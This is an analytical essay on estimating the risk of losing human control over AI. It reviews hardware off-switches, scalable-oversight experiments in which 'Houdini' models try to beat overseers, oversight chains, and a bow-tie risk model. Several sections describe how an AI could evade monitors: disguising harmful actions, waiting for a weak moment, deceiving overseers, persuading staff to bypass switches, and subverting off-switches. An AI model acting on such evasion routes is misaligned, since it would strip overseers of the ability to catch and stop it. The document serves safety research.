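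Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The two main parts are a *guarantee processor*, which watches what an AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a *secure enclosure*, which protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

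*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report, covers the engineering and describes two levels of assurance. A *tamper-evident* enclosure prevents anyone from interfering with a large number of devices without leaving signs. A *tamper-responsive* one permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Evidence of tampering may be enough for an inspector who visits a data centre twice a year, but it would not count as a working layer against control loss, because people would discover the tampering after the harm.

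If the response is permanent, the operator loses a chip to each false alarm. With 100,000 chips and one false alarm per chip every thousand years, that would be 100 chips a year. Petrie and Aarne's 25 requirements include rare false alarms, openness to outside auditors and resistance to invasive attacks.

They compare four places to put the safeguard:

| Where it goes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
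|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip or on its circuit board | best security | slowest to deploy |
| Added to existing equipment | sooner, with less help from the chip's maker | easier to separate from the chip |
| Firmware, the chip's own low-level code | fast | relies on existing hardware security |
| Ordinary software, checked by a secure processor | fast, and outsiders can build it | relies on existing hardware security |

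The last two options rely on existing devices, so the security record of those devices applies to them too. Some of the makers treat physical attacks as out of scope, which is a serious problem when the chip's owner is the possible attacker. The first option avoids some of these problems but takes time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the transition would end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant share of the world's computing capacity would remain outside any such scheme in the meantime.

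FlexHEGs are also designed to be changeable. Their rules can be updated if enough of the agreed parties approve, because nobody knows what rules AI will need in ten years. This lets owners repair mistakes, but much of the uncertainty is then about the approval process instead of the circuit. An assessor would have to estimate how likely someone is to steal, forge or talk their way into enough approvals.

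The evidence for flexHEGs so far consists of a design and an argument. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours them, says they still need considerable research and development. Because flexHEGs have no predecessors, the record formula gives a doubt of 50%. Using secure processors as the comparison class would not justify a much lower figure against an owner with a laboratory.

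Petrie's embedded off-switch is narrower and more detailed. It would put thousands of small *security blocks* into each AI chip. Each block produces a random number and sends it to an authorising body, which returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which each operation reduces. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The off-switch is meant mainly to resist a secret private project with a budget of $1 billion and, more ambitiously, a state that possesses the chips.

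The claimed strength comes from the number of blocks. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block and in another that defeating a majority would be enough. If an attacker has a 0.9 probability of defeating each of 1,000 blocks, independently, the probability of defeating all of them is about 10⁻⁴⁶, but the attacker is practically certain to defeat more than half.

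Blocks of one design probably don't fail independently, because they share its mistakes. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some with different cryptography and some with none. This is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's programs are a reason not to multiply the designs' failure probabilities as if they were independent. All the designs would also depend on the body that issues the licences. Petrie puts the chance that a random number repeats one from an old licence at about 10⁻²⁵. A 1% chance that somebody steals the body's keys would be 10²³ times larger. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate whenever they use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

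The off-switch has a more basic limitation as a layer against control loss, which is that it may act too late. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't interrupt legitimate work. Suppose that a licence lasts 24 hours, an AI system begins something that will cause serious harm within an hour, and the authorising body refuses all renewals from that moment. The licence expires in time only if it has less than an hour left, a 1 in 24 chance, so the pfd is about 0.96 even with perfect hardware. Replacing the cut-off in the three-layer example with this off-switch would give a system pfd of 0.0048, hardly better than the 0.005 with no third layer. The design is still useful for its intended purpose, since it matters little if a stolen chip works for one more day.

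*The Open-Weight Paradox* defends hardware governance by comparing it to door locks, which don't stop every burglary but make burglary harder. That standard is reasonable for chip export rules, where each extra difficulty reduces the number of violations, but poor for the last layer of control, where one successful attempt may be enough for human control to fail.

An operator that only wants to be able to stop its own AI system has an easier task than a regulator, because it doesn't need to defend the switch against the building's owner. It can use a switch with no programmable parts, give the AI system no connection to it, and test it by cutting the power, which makes wear measurable. The remaining doubts are mostly about whether the AI system has another route out and whether it might persuade people with access to the switch to bypass it.

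## Chains of AI overseers and their measured success rates

A reliable off switch helps only if someone notices in time that something is wrong, which gets harder as AI systems become more capable than the people and programs watching them. One proposed answer is *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often weaker models succeed at this in four games, then calculated how often a series of overseers would succeed.

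### Guards and Houdinis

In each game, one model is the Guard, or overseer, and another is the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play both roles against one another. The results for each game form a win-rate matrix, a table in which each cell shows how often the Guard in that row beat the Houdini in that column.

They turned the matrix into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every model gets two scores for each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini, and the Guard's predicted chance of winning is

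1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

A Guard wins half the time against a Houdini with the same score, ten times in eleven when it is 400 points ahead, and once in eleven when it is 400 points behind.

The next step was to compare these game scores with general ability. As a measure of that, Engels and colleagues took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a line with two plateaus. A model too weak to play at all gains nothing from being slightly less weak. Above some threshold, g₁, its score rises steadily with its general ability, g. Above a second threshold, g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, so extra ability is useless:

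```
game score = L                  if g is below g₁
             L + α(g − g₁)      if g is between g₁ and g₂
             L + α(g₂ − g₁)     if g is above g₂
```

L is the lowest score, and α is the slope, or the points gained in the game for each point of general ability. A simple counting game showed all three phases, although the weaker models fitted less closely. For the oversight games, the researchers included a plateau only where the data justified it.

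Guards and Houdinis have separate lines, and their slopes indicate which side gains more as models improve.

| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent | helped both sides, Guards more |
| Debate | a judge hears two models argue and picks the right answer | helped judges, not debaters |
| Backdoor Code | a reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden fault | helped both sides, Houdinis more |
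| Wargames | a monitor tries to contain an AI in a story told by a third model | helped Guards, hardly helped Houdinis |

In Backdoor Code, the worrying case, more capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they did not hide their faults better. The Guards caught the working faults of strong and weak models about equally often.

*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a less reassuring result on a different task. It used four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model as both judges and agents, and tested each pairing on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of an agent's work. The AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew, because larger agents deceived more convincingly. A method that used formal verification, which checks explicit requirements mathematically, outperformed the AI judges by a wider margin as the agents grew. So whether a stronger model is harder to catch probably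 depends on the task and on how much the overseer relies on its own judgment rather than explicit checks.

### When each overseen model becomes the next overseer

Nested oversight is a way to supervise a system much stronger than any model people already trust. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the target system.

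This is a chain, so every step must succeed. If a model defeats its overseer at any step, all the later steps depend on an overseer that nobody should trust. Unlike adding a layer to a stack, adding a step to a chain creates another opportunity to fail, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the other steps sufficiently easier.

Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case where Guards and Houdinis both gain one point in the game per point of general ability. Let G be the general gap, which is how far the target system's general rating exceeds the first Guard's. Let D be the domain gap, which is how far the target's score as a Houdini exceeds the first Guard's score as a Guard. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

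(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))⁻ⁿ

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, the target is much more capable in general but only evenly matched with the first Guard in this game.

| Steps | Chance that a given step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Adding steps helps only up to a point. Each contest becomes easier for the Guard when the two models are closer in general ability, but in this example the Guard wins only 90.9% of the time even against an equally capable Houdini. No step can be safer than that, and because the steps' success rates are multiplied together, the success rate of a long enough chain approaches zero. If the two contests in the second row formed a stack, where winning either is enough, the success rate would be 94% instead of 57.7%.

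The best number of steps depends heavily on how much the game favours the Guard. With both gaps at 400, a Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini. One step then succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%, so a chain lowers the success rate. With a general gap of 1,000 and a domain gap of 0, six steps succeed about 95% of the time. The target is more capable in this second case but easier to oversee. Because the domain gap is 0, Houdinis near the first Guard's level must be much worse at the game, so the chain can start safely.

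### What the four games predict

Engels and colleagues then used the lines they had fitted to the four games. For a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and with the best number of steps in each case, they estimate that oversight succeeds

- 51.7% of the time in Debate,
- 13.5% in Mafia,
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code,
- 9.4% in Wargames.

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks. The other three figures correspond to failure rates of about 90%. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one in 10,000 per year on the probability of damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

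These percentages are extrapolations, though. The 14 models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% comes from extending the lines past the tested models and assuming that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers also did not run a chain of overseers; they measured single contests and multiplied the predicted results.

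The chain's effect on the three-layer example depends on which layer relies on it. Suppose the software monitor is an AI model that became trusted through the two-step chain above, and it blocks nothing if the chain failed. Its pfd is then 0.423 + (0.577 × 0.05), or about 0.45 instead of 0.05. If the other layers are independent, the system's pfd rises ninefold to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the monitor might not reveal its higher pfd, because a model that had deceived its overseer might also behave well during the test.

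### The Compton constant and the control half-life

Engels and colleagues suggest that the chain's failure rate, if measured in more realistic tests, could serve as an estimate of p, the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. They call p the *Compton constant*, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story that they describe as apocryphal, Compton and colleagues calculated a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Compton therefore supported the test. Engels and colleagues list widely differing estimates for AI, from negligible, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 10–20%, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and higher.

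The Compton constant covers one round of oversight. If developers repeat the process at regular intervals, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *control half-life* is the number of intervals after which that chance has fallen to one half:

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

The half-life is about 6.6 rounds for p = 10% and about 69 for p = 1%. At p = 10%, that is 6.6 years with one round a year, or about 20 months with a new model to oversee every three months. Developers could therefore lengthen the half-life by releasing stronger models less often, even if their oversight got no better.

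The formula requires p to be known and the same in every round. If the 10% is instead doubt about a fixed fact that determines whether the method works at all, such as whether the cut-off can be altered, the chance of keeping control never falls below 90% and there is no half-life. If each new system is further ahead of the first trusted overseer, p rises from round to round and control lasts for less time than the formula predicts. Engels and colleagues found that success rates generally fell as the gap between overseer and system grew, and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which builds on their study, cites research by Yang and colleagues in which deception increased with the gap.

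### Limits of the evidence

The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive or escape. In Wargames, the models only described their plans to a narrator, which decided whether the plans had worked. Describing a plausible escape is much easier than carrying one out. However, a model trained to work against its overseers might do better than one told to do so. The researchers could not test this across their range of models because many were proprietary.

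Most of the experiments were run between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Today's models are far more capable in both roles, so the scores and slopes may no longer hold. The slopes were not very stable even then. An online summary of an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reported that Houdinis in Wargames improved with general ability, whereas the paper found that their performance stayed mostly constant.

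Assuming that the steps are independent probably matters less for a chain than for a stack. In the two-step example, each step fails 24% of the time, so both would succeed 76% of the time if their failures always coincided and 52% of the time if they never did. Multiplying the success rates gives 57.7%, nearer the bottom of that range. Although shared weaknesses do serious damage in a stack, they make a chain more likely to succeed if the individual failure rates stay the same.

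### An opponent who chooses when to act

The Houdinis attacked in every game because that was their assigned role. A real AI system with harmful aims could behave well until it expected to win. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over the demands that happen to arrive, so it does not apply when an opponent chooses them.

In the earlier example with easy and hard demands, each of the two programs failed on a tenth of the hard ones.

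| The opponent | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| cannot tell demands apart | 0.001 |
| always picks a hard demand | 0.01 |
| knows a demand that defeats both programs | 1 |

The programs are the same in every row. Only the opponent's knowledge has changed.

The three-layer example gets worse in the same way. In one version, the reviewer and monitor missed 55% and 41% of well-disguised actions. An AI system that always disguised its actions would face a pfd of

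0.55 × 0.41 × 0.001 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

or 45 times the original 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the cut-off's missing stop signals also occurred only on disguised actions, its own pfd on those actions would be 0.0046, and the system's would be about one in a thousand.

Patience has a similar effect. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) consider an attacker who acts only when the chance of success that day is above some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, when there is too much to read. The reviewer's average pfd is still 0.1, but it is 0.55 against an AI system that waits for a busy day. If the system could also tell when the cut-off was broken, the cut-off's pfd of 0.001 would indicate only how long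 the system had to wait.

Failed attempts can help an opponent too. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of success. After 900 failures, the next has a 1% chance. Treating the guesses as independent would give a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, but success is certain. An opponent who learns from failures can therefore be close to succeeding even when there has been no breach so far.

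### Does a probability still mean anything?

Risk analysts argued about the US Department of Homeland Security's use of methods from reactor safety to estimate the risk of terrorism. A common formula multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, objected in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that trees of random events were not enough to model intelligent adversaries.

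Brown and Cox point out that a defender's estimate can change what attackers do. Attackers who learn which attacks the defender considers most likely may choose others, making the estimate wrong. They may also choose the attacks the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, making the estimate right, whereas an estimate of earthquake risk has no effect on earthquakes. If AI developers publish detailed figures on what their monitors miss, later AI systems could conceivably learn from them as attackers do.

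Good data can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox invented these records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with attack B. Attack A has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A log that mixed the blocked actions of strong and weak AI models could mislead a developer in the same way.

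In a reply to their critics, Brown and Cox add that when attackers know things the defender doesn't, the defender's information may not be enough to determine the probabilities of the attackers' actions. They prefer defences that limit the worst expected loss over a set of possible probabilities.

They argued mainly against *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which treats a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, analysts can always state what they believe given the present defences, and should revise it when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference here between terrorists and natural hazards, though they agree that the probability of an attack is the hardest part to estimate. They also argue that avoiding numbers causes errors too. In 1951, US intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious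 possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the others who had agreed to the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

Security specialists have had a similar dispute over whether probabilities apply to deliberate attacks. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that they do, just as they apply to software failures, which people once said were systematic and therefore not random. In their view, "deliberate" and "systematic" describe how a failure comes about, but the system's owner is still uncertain when the next one will happen, and the attacker is uncertain about the system's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini do not expect precise predictions. They think probabilities are useful mainly for comparing designs and exposing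 an expert's assumptions to criticism.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different numbers. It makes sense to hold a degree of belief about what an opponent will do, but not to use a failure rate measured on random demands as that belief.

*Adversarial risk analysis* tries to get from one to the other. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, abilities and way of reasoning, then works out what each possible opponent would do. Unlike standard game theory, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the method doesn't assume that both sides share the same knowledge of the situation. In a very simple version, an analyst might be 60% sure that an AI system can recognise hard demands and would always choose them. The chance that both programs in the earlier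 example fail is then

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0064

The 60% is a guess, but readers can see it and dispute it. An analyst who reported 0.001 would in effect assume 0% without saying so.

Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring each safeguard separately for every category of attack, because attackers control the mix. Brown and Cox's cautious approach needs the same measurements. Suppose one monitor misses 1% of ordinary harmful actions and 60% of disguised ones, while another misses 12% of both. If a tenth of harmful actions are disguised, the first monitor has the better average, missing 6.9% against 12%. If the AI system disguises all of them, the first misses 60% and the second still misses 12%. An operator who doesn't know what the AI system will do should probably prefer the second monitor, but can see this difference only with separate figures for each category.

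Another possibility is a guarantee that holds whichever demands arrive. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several weaker overseers penalise a stronger agent's risky actions, and the system adjusts its caution after each step to keep violations near a chosen rate. With a target of 10%, the rate was 9.7% on programming tasks, where the agent was instructed to insert vulnerabilities, and 10.9% in a set of text-based games. But the guarantee assumes that the system receives feedback on violations after each step, though it tolerates limited delays and errors. This suits frequent violations that people can repair. It offers much less protection against control loss, because there may be no chance to adjust after the first failure.

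## A 2026 model that puts loss of human control at 12.8 per cent

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, posted in June 2026, estimates the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. This covers a much longer period than the Compton constant, which applies to a single round of oversight. The researchers published all their inputs, so readers can use a calculator to work out where the 12.8% comes from and why the interval is so narrow.

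### Six threats and seventeen barriers

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, where the knot would be. Lines run in from possible causes on the left and out to possible consequences on the right, with barriers across them. The left half is a fault tree turned on its side, and the right half is an event tree, which works forwards from an event to its outcomes.

The model's central event is the loss of human control over an AI system that pursues its own strategies. Each of the six threats has a base probability, which is its chance of arising by 2070 before any barrier acts. Each threat also has two or three barriers, each with its own probability of failure on demand (pfd). For each threat, the model multiplies the base probability by the pfds of its barriers, then adds the six results.

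| Threat | Base probability | Barriers and their pfds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 0.15 | containment 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.62% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | adversarial testing and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, limits on computing power 0.4 | 1.98% |
| AI hides its real aims | 0.20 | training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.70% |
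| AI's values become unchangeable | 0.12 | procedures for updating values 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.49% |
| AI subverts its off-switches | 0.14 | hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4 | 2.18% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 0.10 | access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.48% |

The total is 12.4%. The published median is slightly higher because four of the base probabilities have ranges that extend further upwards than downwards.

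Adding the six paths' probabilities treats the threats as mutually exclusive, which is doubtful because an AI system that hid its aims might also seek power and disable its off-switch. The assumption has little effect on the total, which would be 11.8% instead of 12.8% if the paths were independent. But at the top of their ranges, the six base probabilities add up to 1.28, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1.

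### Where the inputs come from

The researchers took their figures from books, surveys, reports and online discussions, and did not test any barriers. In their appendix, they credit the 0.65 for the hardware failsafe to a report by RAND, a research organisation. They admit to having "no direct quote" for the range of 0.55 to 0.75, which they inferred from a report by the company Gladstone AI. The same admission appears beside 11 of the 17 barriers.

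Some of the evidence has little to do with the barrier it is used to rate. The 0.6 for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person, pretending to be an AI system, tried to talk another into releasing it. The model also gives worldwide limits on computing power a pfd of 0.4, lower than its figure for a physical switch, although the notes describe global enforcement as unlikely.

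If the hardware layer's pfd were 0.65 instead of 0.001 and the other layers were unchanged, the pfd of the three-layer system would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.00325, or 650 times the original. But the two hardware figures describe different demands, since 0.001 covers random faults and 0.65 applies when an AI system is already trying to defeat the switch.

A more serious problem is that several inputs come from experts' estimates of catastrophe as a whole. For example, the base probability for power-seeking starts from a survey whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, from which the researchers infer about 18% for this threat. They later note that their result agrees with expert surveys, but this is weak confirmation because similar opinions went into the model.

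### A thousand draws

The researchers gave each input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For the hardware failsafe, these are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. The three values define a *triangular distribution*, in which probability peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at the lowest and highest.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* then draws a random value for every input, calculates the total and repeats this many times, in this case 1,000. The median is the middle total when all the totals are ranked, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 50 and the highest 50. More runs would make these figures steadier but would not make the inputs more accurate.

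This interval shows how much the answer varies if the ranges and the model's structure are correct. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true probability of losing control lies between 11.3% and 14.4%.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The left half of the bow-tie has 23 inputs, and the simulation draws each one independently. In a typical run some are high and others low, so their errors largely cancel. In the same way, the total of 23 dice is almost always near its average, although any single die may show a one or a six.

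Real errors in these inputs probably would not cancel out. If AI systems are better at deception than the researchers assumed, monitoring, adversarial testing and training to accept correction could all work less well than they assumed. The simulation even draws a separate value for the same barrier each time it appears. Alignment techniques appear on three paths, so a single run can treat them as strong against one threat and weak against another.

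The table shows how much this matters. Its figures are this reference's own calculations from the study's inputs, and the first two rows are approximate.

| How the inputs vary | Total |
|---|---|
| All independently | 90% interval of 11.1–14.8% |
| Each repeated barrier has one value per run | 90% interval of 10.7–15.2% |
| All rise and fall together | 90% interval of 6.4–23.5% |
| All at their lowest values | 4.3% |
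| All at their highest values | 30.1% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the published interval because it also leaves out the most extreme 10% of cases, and its range is more than five times as wide. Perfect correlation is too pessimistic, but nothing in the study supports assuming zero correlation.

The study's sensitivity test moved only the six base probabilities, first all to their low ends and then all to their high ends, and the total ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The study nevertheless describes its narrow interval as a sign of robustness under the model's assumptions.

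Nuclear engineers call this problem the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. If the failure rates of two similar valves come from the same data, an error in the data affects both. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of reactors, warns that ignoring this correlation makes both the average risk and its uncertainty too small. In the bow-tie model, full correlation raises the average only from 12.9% to about 13.6%, so ignoring it mainly makes the interval too narrow.

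The *failures* could also be linked, even if every pfd were known exactly. If the failures of the barriers on a path overlapped as much as possible given their pfds, the path would fail as often as its best barrier. With all inputs at their central values, the total would then be 37.7%, which is higher than the 30.1% from setting every input to its worst value. More runs would not reveal this, because every run multiplies the pfds as if the barriers failed independently.

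### A perfect failsafe on one path

In this model, a hardware failsafe that never failed would lower the central total only from 12.4% to 10.3%, because it is on just one of the six paths. The recalculated totals below show the effect of making one barrier at a time perfect.

| Perfect barrier | Paths it blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.4% |
| Hardware failsafe | 1 | 10.3% |
| Monitoring | 2 | 8.3% |
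| International governance | 2 | 8.0% |
| Limits on computing power | 3 | 6.7% |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 6.6% |

The ranking largely reflects how many paths the researchers placed each barrier on. But an operator might well use a hardware switch against an AI system that was seeking power or improving itself. If the failsafe stood on every path except human misuse, the total would be 9.7% with a pfd of 0.65 and 2.5% with a perfect device. Making it perfect would then cut the risk by 7.2 percentage points instead of 2.2.

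Neither arrangement is clearly right. A switch is useless if nobody notices that an AI system is hiding its aims, and a person who wants to misuse the system won't switch it off. But the study's finding that off-switches have a relatively small effect follows mainly from how the model is drawn, so it is poor evidence against spending money on them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but analysts must examine other pathways and shared weaknesses before making claims about the overall risk. They give no numerical probability of extinction.

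### The severity score

The right side of the bow-tie shows six consequences, from economic breakdown to human extinction, and barriers that might limit the damage. The researchers rate the severity of each consequence from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale and report an expected severity of 1.85 if control is lost. They conclude that the barriers would usually keep the harm low to moderate.

That conclusion does not follow from their formula, which multiplies each consequence's severity by its barriers' pfds and also by the probability of losing control. The score is therefore low largely because control probably won't be lost. Without that factor, the central inputs give 14.1 on a scale that ends at 10, because the formula adds up consequences that can happen together, such as infrastructure collapse and resource shortages.

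### The case for publishing such a number

The researchers acknowledge most of the problems on the left side. They list among their assumptions that the barriers are independent and the threats mutually exclusive, call their estimates subjective and highly uncertain, and warn that correlated failures could make the risk higher than the model's estimate. They present the model as a framework for others to refine with new data.

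The model's openness is an advantage because a reader who thinks 0.65 is wrong for a hardware failsafe can change it and see the effect. Nobody can do that with an expert's statement that the risk is "about 10%". Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. They also point out that two models may disagree about the total risk and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Showing this for the bow-tie model would require other researchers to draw the paths independently and find the same ranking.

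There are also strong objections to relying on the total. Carlucci and colleagues considered bow-ties but chose systems-theory methods. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk, and that nobody can check a model of catastrophe against catastrophes that have never happened. I would use the 12.8 per cent as a worked example and not as a forecast.

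### Asking experts in a structured way

There are better ways to obtain the inputs, such as *expert elicitation*, in which a facilitator asks specialists for probabilities using a fixed procedure designed to limit bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that without such a procedure, an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this approach to estimate how much AI helps criminals and states carry out cyberattacks. They built nine models that each combine the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated the level of risk without AI from threat reports and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each model.

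For one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company, the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 such estimates.

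The levels of ability came from two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated what attackers could do with an AI system that could solve a task of a given difficulty. When a new AI model appears, analysts can enter its test results without repeating the whole exercise. The inputs to the bow-tie study have no comparable link to anything measurable.

Murray and colleagues dealt with dependence partly by asking for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds *given that the previous step has succeeded*. An attacker skilled enough to break in may also be good at avoiding detection, so this is better than asking about each step separately. The bow-tie researchers could have asked how often the kill switches fail once an AI system has defeated the hardware failsafe. They note that AI systems may disable several switches, but their model multiplies 0.65 by 0.6 as if the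 two failures were independent. If the second figure rose to 0.8, as THERP's formula for high dependence implies, that path would contribute 2.9% instead of 2.2%.

Second, their Monte Carlo simulation takes all the values in a run from a single expert. Suppose that an optimist gives each of the 23 bow-tie inputs its lowest value and a pessimist gives each its highest. Drawing one expert per run would produce 4.3% half the time and 30.1% the other half, with an average of 17.2%. Drawing an expert separately for each input would give an average of 13.1%, and only about one run in four million would use the same expert throughout, so the disagreement between the experts would almost disappear from the result.

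Expert elicitation has its own weaknesses. Experts should usually give a wider range when their estimate is further from the group's, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another gave a value only a third of the starting figure for an attack without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

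Because experts' time is scarce, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other scenarios. Its probability estimates for the ransomware attack were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In two scenarios, total risk appeared to fall when attackers used the AI systems of late 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed some very costly outcomes and lowered the average. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable AI systems might bias their answers when asked to estimate the risk from AI.

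Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Loss of control is even harder to estimate than cybercrime because it lacks a long record of real incidents.

### Bayesian networks and broad bands

Murray and colleagues organised their estimates as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show what each probability depends on. If the AI system in the three-layer example may be either clumsy or skilled at disguise, the example becomes a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the system's skill to the reviewer and the monitor. An analyst could add similar arrows to the bow-tie model, from the AI system's ability to each barrier it might defeat.

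Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk instead assume independent inputs, which they say is rarely justified. Modellers do this partly because accounting for the links between inputs takes a lot of work. Five inputs have ten possible pairwise links, while the bow-tie's 23 have 253. A Bayesian network needs only the links that matter, but a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes still needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as when an AI system learns from a monitor and its developers then improve the monitor.

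Another option is a *copula*, a mathematical function that combines separate probability distributions with a chosen degree of dependence between them. An analyst could use one to make the bow-tie's inputs rise and fall partly together, which would give an interval somewhere between the first and third rows of the recalculation. The analyst would still have to choose the degree of dependence. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about such extra figures can cancel out the benefit of including them, which is a good argument for a smaller model.

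Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid precise inputs. They argue that engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. In the paper's method, assessors combine test results with an analysis of how the system's abilities could lead to harm, then place each risk in one band of likelihood and another of severity, each of which might span a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions, and trace how uncertainty passes from one step to the next.

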